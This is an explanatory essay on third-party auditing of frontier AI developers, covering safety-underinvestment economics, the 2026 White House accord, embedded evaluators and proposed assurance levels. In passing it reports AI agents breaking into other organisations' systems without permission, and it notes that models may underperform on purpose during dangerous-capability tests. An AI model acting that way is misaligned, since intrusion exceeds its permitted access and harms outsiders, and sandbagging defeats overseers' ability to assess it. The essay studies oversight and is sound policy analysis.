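# Third-party accountability for AI systems and whether it gives developers a reason to improve safety

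## What third-party accountability is, and why developers may spend too little on safety

Third-party accountability for artificial intelligence means that someone other than an AI developer and its customers examines the developer's systems or practices and reports the findings, which exposes the developer to consequences. Accounting firms have long checked the books of listed companies, and laboratories have long tested electrical goods, but the practice is new in AI. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test their own models before release and publish some of the results. A small number of outside organisations also test some of these models, mostly at the developers' invitation. People in government, research and the industry disagree about how much outside examination there should be, who should pay for it, and whether it would change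 how developers behave.

The last of these disagreements is about incentives. If a developer already had every reason to spend the right amount on safety, an outside examiner could correct its mistakes but could give it little further reason to improve safety.

### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European Union institutions, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more loosely, to mean something close to good behaviour.

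Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences, even if no one imposes them, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can be rewards. The body holding someone to account doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can usually expose bad administration but not punish it, and leaves that to a parliament. Most AI auditors can likewise find fault but depend on customers, insurers, courts or regulators to act on it.

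Under this definition, transparency alone is not enough. A developer that publishes a long safety document is accountable only if a specific body reads it, questions it and can impose consequences on the developer. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, applies Bovens's idea to AI and lists five elements that must all be present: an actor, a forum, standards, a process of explanation, and implications for the actor. Standards are a weak point in AI, because an auditor without an agreed standard can describe what a developer did but has little basis for calling it inadequate.

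### Who examines, and by what means

The first party is the developer, as when OpenAI's staff test an OpenAI model. A second party is a customer or business partner, such as a bank that inspects a developer's security before signing a contract. Third parties are everyone else, including government institutes, university researchers, non-profit testers and firms that sell audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives the usual argument for involving third parties, which is that they could have fewer conflicts of interest than internal reviewers and add expertise the developer lacks.

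Third parties are not always independent. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is still a third party. On a literal reading, a competitor is one too, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. Some outside work involves no accountability, because the developer does not answer to the people doing it. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers bringing in assessors simply to add capacity during busy periods of testing.

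An *evaluation* is a test of what a model or system can do or tends to do. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for dangerous abilities before release. An *audit* is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated claims, standards or laws that ends in a reported conclusion. An auditor may use evaluations as evidence, along with documents and interviews. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, did an early audit when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. An audit's *assurance level* is a grade showing how much its conclusion rests on evidence the auditor checked rather than on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four such levels and place METR's review at the lowest, which they regard as the best that current practice achieves.

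*Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. ISO's *conformity assessment*, a guide from the international standards organisation, treats it as another name for third-party conformity assessment. An AI company might, for example, obtain a certificate that its management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. *Accreditation* is a higher body's approval of the certifiers or auditors themselves. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, has been working on a scheme to accredit the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. When the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) appeared, certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any.

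A *rating* places developers on a scale. For example, the non-profit SaferAI grades their risk management. *Licensing* makes an activity illegal without permission from a public authority. An AI licensing law could, for example, require a permit to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

### What an outsider can examine

The narrowest object an evaluator can examine is the model, the trained network by itself. The evaluator might test whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The next is the deployed system, which is the model plus the filters, instructions, software tools and monitoring used with it. The system can be much more or less dangerous than the model alone. A filter may block harmful answers that the model would otherwise give, while access to the internet or to a company's files may let the model do damage that it could not do in a chat window.

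The broadest thing an assessor can examine is the organisation, including who can stop a release, how well the company guards its models against theft, and what its staff do with models it never sells. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction error", which is treating a finding about one component as if it settled the risk of the whole. They point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching the public, and that outside assessors, as of December 2025, concentrated on technical systems and gave comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by Apollo Research, which does such work itself, divides the field more finely into audits of AI systems, training plans, deployment plans, security and governance. The organisation matters most for the question of incentives, because people in the company decide how much to spend on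 safety. An examiner who sees only the model sees the effects of that decision and has to guess at the rest.

### Why a developer may spend too little

To economists, a company spends too little on safety when it falls short of the efficient level of care, the point at which one more dollar of precaution prevents just one dollar of expected harm, counting harm to everybody. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, starts from the textbook result that companies would choose this level if they were perfectly rational and informed and the courts made them pay as the law intends. He then lists the distortions that lead companies away from it. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the insurance remedy he favours, though he reports that it did not fund the research.) Arguments about AI rely mainly on three of these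 distortions.

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so those who cause it have little reason to avoid it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a $10 million safety measure would lower the chance of a $4 billion accident by one percentage point. It would prevent $40 million of expected harm, four times what it costs. But the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lost business, lawsuits and damage to its own property, and other people would bear the rest. The measure is therefore worth only $4 million to the developer, which skips it because it costs $10 million.

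The general condition is short. Write *C* for the cost of the measure, *H* for the harm, *Δp* for the reduction in its probability, and *s* for the share of the harm that the developer bears. A developer that looks only at its own costs buys the measure when

*s* × *Δp* × *H* > *C*.

With the figures above, *s* would have to exceed one quarter. A developer that knows the risk exactly and isn't reckless can still decline to pay for a measure that fails this test.

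Other parties can receive the benefits of a developer's safety work, just as they can bear the harms from its systems. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing companies build products on it. The provider may underinvest in safety because it is not fully paid for the gains its investment brings to others in the chain. Trout similarly argues that safety research has high upfront costs and that rivals can learn from it without helping to pay for it.

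**Information asymmetry** means that the seller knows more about a product's quality or danger than buyers, regulators or the public do. The economist George Akerlof gave the classic account in a 1970 paper on the "market for lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the cars on sale are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are worth $4,000. Owners know which kind they have, but buyers cannot tell, so they offer the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars want at least $8,000, so they withdraw them. Buyers then realise that only lemons remain, and the price drops to $4,000. Good cars disappear from the market even though buyers would have paid up to $10,000 for a car they knew was good.

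AI systems fit the pattern fairly well, since users often cannot judge a system's reliability before they commit to it. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), a user study, simulates such a market. Some of its lemons have the same measured accuracy as the good systems, so a benchmark score alone would not expose them. Safety is even harder to see than accuracy. Brundage and colleagues describe the result as adverse selection, in which careful developers have higher costs than less careful ones who make similar claims.

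Better information for customers would only partly correct the underspending on safety. A customer who knew everything about the $4 billion accident would pay extra to protect herself, but she would have no more reason than the developer to pay to protect strangers.

Competition may lead developers to spend too little on safety, because a developer that pauses for another month of testing may lose its lead to one that does not. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), if one company cuts its testing, it gains ground, and its rivals cut theirs to catch up. They all end up roughly where they started, but each invests less in safety than it would have preferred. No company can solve this alone, because the worst outcome for a company is to keep testing while its rivals cut back. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts,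 one comment predicts that market forces will push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable".

Competition can also encourage safety. In Tsoy's model, competition among the companies that build products generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The effect seems to depend on whether buyers can tell how safe a product is and want that safety for themselves, or mainly reward whichever company releases first.

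These arguments rest on theory and expert judgement, and they do not measure the size of the shortfall. Developers do spend on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists twelve companies that have published safety frameworks, documents describing how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold.

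Developers have selfish reasons to spend on safety. Customers abandon products that hurt them, and courts can award damages. Trout finds much less evidence of distortion for accidents that harm a product's own users, and for frequent small accidents, than for catastrophes that harm outsiders. A good safety record also helps developers win contracts from governments and cautious businesses. And developers fear an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania that set back the whole American nuclear industry. But that fear is a weaker motive than it seems, because every company would share the damage to the industry's reputation and each considers only its own part. In the running example, the developer's tenth already includes reasons like these, which is why it values the measure at $4 million rather than zero.

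### From scrutiny to a changed decision

Sometimes an outside finding is enough by itself to get a developer to improve safety. A developer that had underestimated a risk to its own business would want to know about it. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems before release and that the developers then fixed them.

The developer in the example is a harder case, because it understands the risk and skips the measure anyway. For outside scrutiny to change its mind, four links have to hold:

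1. **Detection.** Someone outside discovers that the measure is missing.
2. **Truthful reporting.** Whoever discovers it says so, to someone in a position to act.
3. **Consequence.** Customers, insurers, courts or regulators respond. Apollo Research, itself an auditor, argues that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them if they are to improve safety.
4. **Sufficient size.** The consequence outweighs the saving. By skipping the measure the developer keeps $10 million and takes on $4 million of extra expected loss, so it comes out $6 million ahead, and the expected consequence has to exceed that.

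If one link is weak, the others must be stronger to make up for it. Suppose detection, truthful reporting and a response each had a 50% chance of happening, given that the one before it had happened. A consequence would then follow in one case out of eight, and it would have to cost the developer more than $48 million to change the decision.

There are five competing views on how to supply these links. One is that customers, investors and the developers' own interest will produce enough outside auditing without compulsion. A second is that the law should require audits, as it does for the accounts of listed companies. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Required Evaluations* (2024) leans this way, favouring mandatory independent evaluations "where warranted". A third is that governments should license private verifiers, known as independent verification organisations,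 and let them compete to certify developers. Trout and other advocates of liability and insurance would make developers pay for the harm they cause and rely on insurers, whose own money would be at stake, to insist on precautions. Supporters of the fifth view distrust any of these arrangements in which the developer picks or pays its examiner, and look instead to public inspectors and outside researchers whom the developer can neither choose nor dismiss.

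## The view that market pressure and voluntary audits are enough

People who expect the market to produce enough safety accept that an AI accident can hurt strangers, but they think the developer bears more of the damage than critics suppose, because it depends on people who can leave. A hospital that gets dangerous advice from a model can switch to a rival's, an investor can sell, and a researcher who dislikes how her employer handles risk can find another job. Outside auditors help these people tell careful companies from careless ones. On this view, the law doesn't need to require audits, because careful developers will ask for them.

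The most detailed account of this pressure comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who tries to apply it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and calls this a "race to the top". His account is one executive's recollection, gives no count of cases, and makes his company look good. The mechanism is still plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But it can only spread practices that researchers notice and care about, and Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a race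 to the bottom.

Another example came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company had to be able to make very confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". That sounds like concern for reputation. But OpenAI also had a White House meeting about public fears of AI the day after the halt, so market pressure may not have been the only reason for it.

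Investors may discourage spending on safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investment, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei warned about the race. An investor who hopes to sell within a few years has little reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster.

### Why silence might give a bad developer away

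Customers and staff can reward good practices only if they can recognise them. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how sellers might solve this problem without being forced to. Their argument is the main theoretical support for voluntary auditing, and its outcome is the opposite of that in Akerlof's used-car market.

Suppose five companies sell AI systems that buyers can't tell apart. The systems are worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 a month to a buyer, depending on how safe they are. Each company knows what its own system is worth and can prove it at no cost. If all five keep quiet, buyers offer the average, $60.

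1. The company with the $100 system loses $40 a month by keeping quiet, so it discloses.
2. Buyers now know that the best system is not among the silent ones. The average of the remaining four is $50, and the company with the $80 system discloses.
3. The average falls to $40, and the company with the $60 system discloses.
4. Only the $40 and $20 systems remain, with an average of $30. The company with the $40 system discloses.
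5. Buyers conclude that the last silent company has the $20 system. It gains nothing by keeping quiet.

Economists call this process unravelling. It also gives companies a reason to improve, because a company that makes its system worth $10 more to buyers can prove it and charge $10 more.

The argument depends above all on verification, because the example assumes that a company can stay silent but cannot lie. If the company with the $20 system could claim to have the $100 one, buyers would ignore all such claims and go back to offering $60. Developers' safety reports fall somewhere between proof and assertion. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Developers also cannot publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent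 evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An auditor can instead examine the confidential evidence and publish only a conclusion, but buyers then have to trust the auditor, whom the developer will usually have chosen and paid.

Proof must also be cheap. Write *q* for what a system is worth to buyers, *c* for the cost of proving it, and *p* for the average worth of the systems whose makers keep quiet. A company discloses when

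*q* − *c* > *p*.

If an audit costs the equivalent of $15 a month, the companies with the three best systems still disclose. The company with the $40 system would keep only $25 after paying the auditor, less than the $30 it gets by not disclosing. Buyers therefore can't tell the two worst systems apart, and these are the ones they most need to identify.

Buyers must also believe that the company has something to disclose. A developer that never tested whether its model can help make a pathogen has no result to disclose, and buyers can't easily distinguish it from a developer that ran the test and hid a bad result. A developer that expects a bad result may therefore prefer not to run the test. Buyers also need common measures. If one company publishes a test of hacking ability and another a test of honesty, buyers can't rank them or infer much from either company's silence on the other's test.

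Even in simple markets, unravelling can stop before every seller discloses. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after American law made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. The low-fat dressings already carried labels. The unlabelled ones varied widely in fat content, and the fattiest lost market share once the law required labels. So shoppers had not been assuming the worst about dressings without labels. Fat is also much easier to measure than the risk that an AI system will cause a disaster.

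Even perfect disclosure would not make developers account for harm to outsiders. In the running example, an audit proving that the $10 million measure was in place would change the decision only if customers, investors and recruits together made the measure worth over $6 million more to the developer. They might do so for a measure that protects customers' data, but they are unlikely to for one that mainly protects outsiders.

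### What competition does to safety spending

Tsoy models mathematically how much self-interest motivates companies in an AI supply chain to improve safety. His example is a group of competing travel agencies that run their customer chatbots on one provider's language model. An agency loses money and damages its reputation when its chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, so each agency has a selfish reason to want a safer chatbot.

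The companies move in a fixed order. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. Each agency then bargains with the provider over its fee, decides how much extra safety work to do on its own copy, and finally chooses how much to sell. Accidents hurt only the agencies in the basic model. The provider gains from safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model. (Tsoy reports that making the provider liable as well leads to similar results.)

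An agency's cost per sale, counting accidents, is

*a* + *b* / *N*^*β*,

where *N* is the total safety work behind its chatbot, *a* is the cost that would remain if that work were perfect, *b* is the extra cost of imperfect safety, and *β* measures how quickly safety work pays off. If safety work costs *λ* per unit, and *A* is the profit an agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit, the agency aims for

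*N* = (*βbA* / *λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

It buys whatever part of this the provider has not supplied. The agencies do less if the provider does more, but the total never falls.

Competition enters through *A*. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, and its rivals respond by selling less, which raises its profit further. The industry as a whole gains less, because part of the agency's gain is its rivals' loss. If the agencies could agree on a level of safety that maximised their joint profit, they would choose a lower one. With *m* agencies, and *γ* measuring how similar their services are on a scale from 0 to 1, *A* is larger than the joint-profit figure by a factor of

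(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*).

With five agencies, *γ* = 1/2 and *β* = 1, the factor is about 2.3, and each agency aims for about 1.5 times as much safety work as the industry would choose jointly.

More competition does not always bring more safety, because each new rival takes sales from every agency, and an agency that sells less gains less from making each sale safer. In the same example, the agencies also aim for slightly less safety than would maximise "market welfare", Tsoy's term for profits plus the benefit to consumers. That measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so the real shortfall could be larger.

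The provider has a different problem, which is that it collects only part of what a safety improvement is worth to the agencies. Suppose an improvement would be worth $1 million to each of ten agencies, and the provider's bargaining power lets it collect half of that in subscription fees. It would refuse to spend $7 million on the improvement, because it would get back only $5 million of the $10 million gain. The agencies would be better off sharing the cost, but each bargains separately, after the provider has already decided what to spend. Rivalry pushes the other way by making each agency willing to pay for safety that the industry as a whole would not want, so Tsoy concludes only that the provider *may* underinvest.

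Tsoy's model supports the market view for everyday faults, such as toxic replies and bad advice, which hurt the business that uses the system. It excludes catastrophic risk, so it doesn't support the view for large disasters. Tsoy also assumes that access to the AI model does not let one firm drive its competitors out of the market, which may not hold in a fast-moving industry. Assuming perfect audits and large enough fines, he finds that a minimum safety standard would not reduce safety spending and could raise it, though an overly strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

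### The White House accord

The largest attempt so far to organise voluntary auditing followed a summer of security incidents. In the most serious, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident.

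On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The two-page document contained four commitments and no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

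| Commitment in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
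| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed | First compliance review by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

The last date is less firm than the others. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The companies must hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, and they have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. The first auditors may therefore have to judge controls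 without an agreed standard for what is good enough. Their reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so the forum, in Bovens's terms, is part of the company it judges.

Supporters of the accord rely on the pressures described at the start of this section. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that if something goes wrong, "their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also expected the companies to police each other. Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. The signatories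 also left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law.

Trump is right that a company could be ruined by its own accident. But it can lose no more than its own value, and a large enough disaster would cause far greater losses to other people. The idea that companies will police each other is less convincing. A company might want to expose a rival's failings, but the accord gives it no right to inspect the rival, and a scandal at one company can damage public trust in all of them.

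Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, called for liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, "whose costs are borne by the American people". The accord does not address this externality argument, because none of its four commitments makes a developer pay for harm to outsiders. NPR adds that the companies had already taken or promised some of the measures. The accord could still matter for any signatory that had no outside auditor before, and a public deadline makes it easier to see who has failed to hire one. Some US states have begun to legislate on audits, but the accord creates no legal duty.

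### Evaluators inside the company

Two and a half weeks before the accord, Amodei had proposed a more demanding form of voluntary scrutiny. He wanted each frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the access as permanent.

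An evaluator who arrives just before release sees little of how a company behaves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. (Apollo is preparing to do this kind of work, so it would benefit if developers agreed.)

Amodei's proposal lets evaluators publish their findings, but Anthropic may remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. It may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Critics interviewed for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* were unconvinced. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a developer that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game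 in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial.

Redaction interferes with the inference the disclosure argument depends on, because a reader who sees a blacked-out passage cannot tell whether it hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. Amodei's rule against hiding bad news helps only if someone other than Anthropic can check how the company applies it. But a ban on all redaction would also be hard to defend, since an honest report on a model's hacking ability might contain instructions a criminal could use.

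The other main worry is capture, in which examiners gradually come to share the outlook of the people they examine. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This is hard to avoid, because Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and they can hardly learn how a company works without getting to know its staff.

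Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the case against METR, the non-profit that Amodei had named as an example. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point undermines the comparison with banking, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

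If Anthropic expelled METR, however, customers, staff and journalists would probably take it as a sign that the evaluators had found something bad, because Anthropic made its promise in public. That risk to its reputation gives Anthropic some reason to keep the arrangement even without a law. It does less to discourage quieter measures, such as answering questions slowly or choosing a friendlier evaluator next time.

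Anthropic has since put the plan into practice, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees now work in its offices, and Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The company also named the biological-risk specialist SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The accord gives all six signatories until the end of December to hire an auditor.

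Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Its agreement with Accenture shows that independence may be hard to judge. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the technology's success. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

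Anthropic has proposed rules that would require the largest developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, the proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Amodei wants the law to go further, and in September he called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. In November he included them, along with compulsory testing and auditing, among five principles for AI legislation. He still believes that good examples can lead rivals to improve, but he no longer proposes relying on them alone.

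## Compulsory audits on the model of financial accounting

Since the 1930s American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to hire an independent accountant. The company writes its own financial statements, and the accountant checks a sample of the records behind them, looks at the company's internal controls and signs an opinion on whether the statements are fair. Investors can rely on this opinion because the accountant has seen records that they can't. Supporters of compulsory AI audits want the same arrangement for safety, with the developer making the claims and an outside professional signing an opinion on them.

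When audits are voluntary and expensive, the makers of the worst systems can hide how bad those systems are by declining an audit, as in the earlier example of five companies. A law that makes every company pay for an audit removes that option.

The advocacy group Transparency Coalition compares AI audits with financial audits in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. It argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on every opinion and that a single fraud can destroy a firm. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the example is only partly reassuring, because Andersen approved the accounts despite having a great deal of reputation to lose, and Enron's shareholders had lost their money before Andersen collapsed.

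Accountants also share a unit, money, and detailed rules for counting it, while AI auditors have no equivalent. The law firm Cooley notes that AI auditors must assess judgements about catastrophic risk and verify that precautions work, which will be unfamiliar to companies used to financial or privacy audits.

### Why publishing reports is not enough

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest case for auditing frontier developers in this way. Several of them work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and so could gain from a demand for audits. They first point out that published test results rarely include enough detail for readers to know how the developer ran the test, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Developers could publish more than they do, but not everything, because of the security and commercial secrecy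 concerns already described.

Private evidence will probably become more important, because developers may keep dangerous models for internal use or selected customers, and outsiders testing public products would never see them. Models may also learn to perform badly on purpose when tested for dangerous abilities, which an outsider who sees only the answers would struggle to notice.

Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about compulsion, acknowledging that a legal requirement could burden developers without a matching gain in safety. But they worry that if auditing stays optional, careful developers will bear its costs while the public remains exposed to the careless ones. They also doubt that customers can press every company to accept an audit, because some developers do not sell to businesses or have not released a product. They formally recommend that governments demand audits of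 the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, but consider a general requirement for developers above some threshold the more comprehensive approach.

They want private firms to do the auditing and governments to supervise it. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that private auditors would also keep any single institution from holding all the power over AI oversight.

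### The whole company, for a limited time

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which auditors can fall into the abstraction error mentioned earlier, and be right about one model but wrong about the company:

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while a riskier internal version with wider permissions goes unexamined.
- The developer changes the product after the audit, for example by connecting a new tool or relaxing a filter.
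- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm when other software breaks the task into many small steps.
- The public product is well protected but the computers that store the model are not. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the filters.

Advocates of compulsory audits want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so records of how a company used its chips can reveal a model it didn't disclose. Examining governance helps auditors decide, among other things, how far to trust the rest of the evidence. For example, a reassuring risk assessment is less credible if its author would have lost a bonus by delaying the release.

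Financial accounts cover a past year, but a developer may change an AI system soon after it is audited. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If the developer materially changed one of these, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditor had reviewed the system again. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated tools to monitor the product's behaviour continuously.

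Nobody has settled how large a change to an AI system should invalidate an audit's conclusion. If every small update invalidated it, a developer might put off updates that would make its product safer. If only a new model invalidated it, customers could go on relying on an audit of a product that has since changed substantially.

### Four levels of assurance

A weak audit can be worse than none if people mistake it for a strong one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose labeling each audit with one of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

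**AAL-1, limited assurance**, covers one system, usually takes a few weeks and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor queries several versions of the model with safety filters on and off, reads a small number of internal documents and interviews key staff. This can expose dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious discrepancies between a company's policies and its paperwork. The auditor relies on the company's statements for most other things, including how it trained the model and whether it has other models.

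**AAL-2, moderate assurance**, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, reads records of release decisions and incidents, samples training logs and interviews staff in several departments. She also confirms that the model she tests is the one customers use. She should be able to catch a company that publishes only its favourable results, or one whose staff ignore its written rules. But she assumes her samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving her.

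**AAL-3, high assurance**, is a multi-year commitment. Auditors can examine any of the company's systems or decisions, watch major decisions as the company makes them, and account for the computing power it uses so that it can't hide a large training run. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditors. The assurance still depends on the monitoring tools working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

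**AAL-4, very high assurance**, is for cases where a powerful organisation may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make surprise inspections, test chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. These audits are modelled more on arms control than on accounting, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that they could one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss a method of evasion that nobody had anticipated.

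In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain and depended on heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The METR team that moved into Anthropic's offices in October has a length of stay and access to staff that seem closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1.

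Cost is a weak objection to audits at these levels. A $1 million audit is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. The limits on what the auditor can detect are a more serious problem. The developer in the running example knowingly skips the $10 million safety measure. An AAL-2 auditor would probably notice that the measure was missing if she sampled the right system, but a developer willing to skip it might also be willing to steer her away from that system, and she isn't equipped to detect that.

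### Auditing the auditors

A developer that must hire an auditor may look for a lenient one. American accounting had this problem, and the profession largely regulated itself until the Enron scandal. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB. The board is a private non-profit supervised by the federal securities regulator. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work, and can fine them or bar them from auditing those companies.

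Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would write standards that take effect once the government approves them, accredit auditors, and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Its inspectors could give a second auditor the same access as the first and compare their conclusions. As a non-profit outside the civil service, the body could pay more than a government department, which would help it hire people whom AI companies also want. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for either industry to capture the board.

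The new body would also have to avoid deterring good auditors. An auditing firm is much smaller than the companies it examines, and it might turn down the riskiest systems if a developer could sue it over an honest report that lowered the developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They would keep it narrow, because broad immunity could leave nobody liable when an audited system causes harm.

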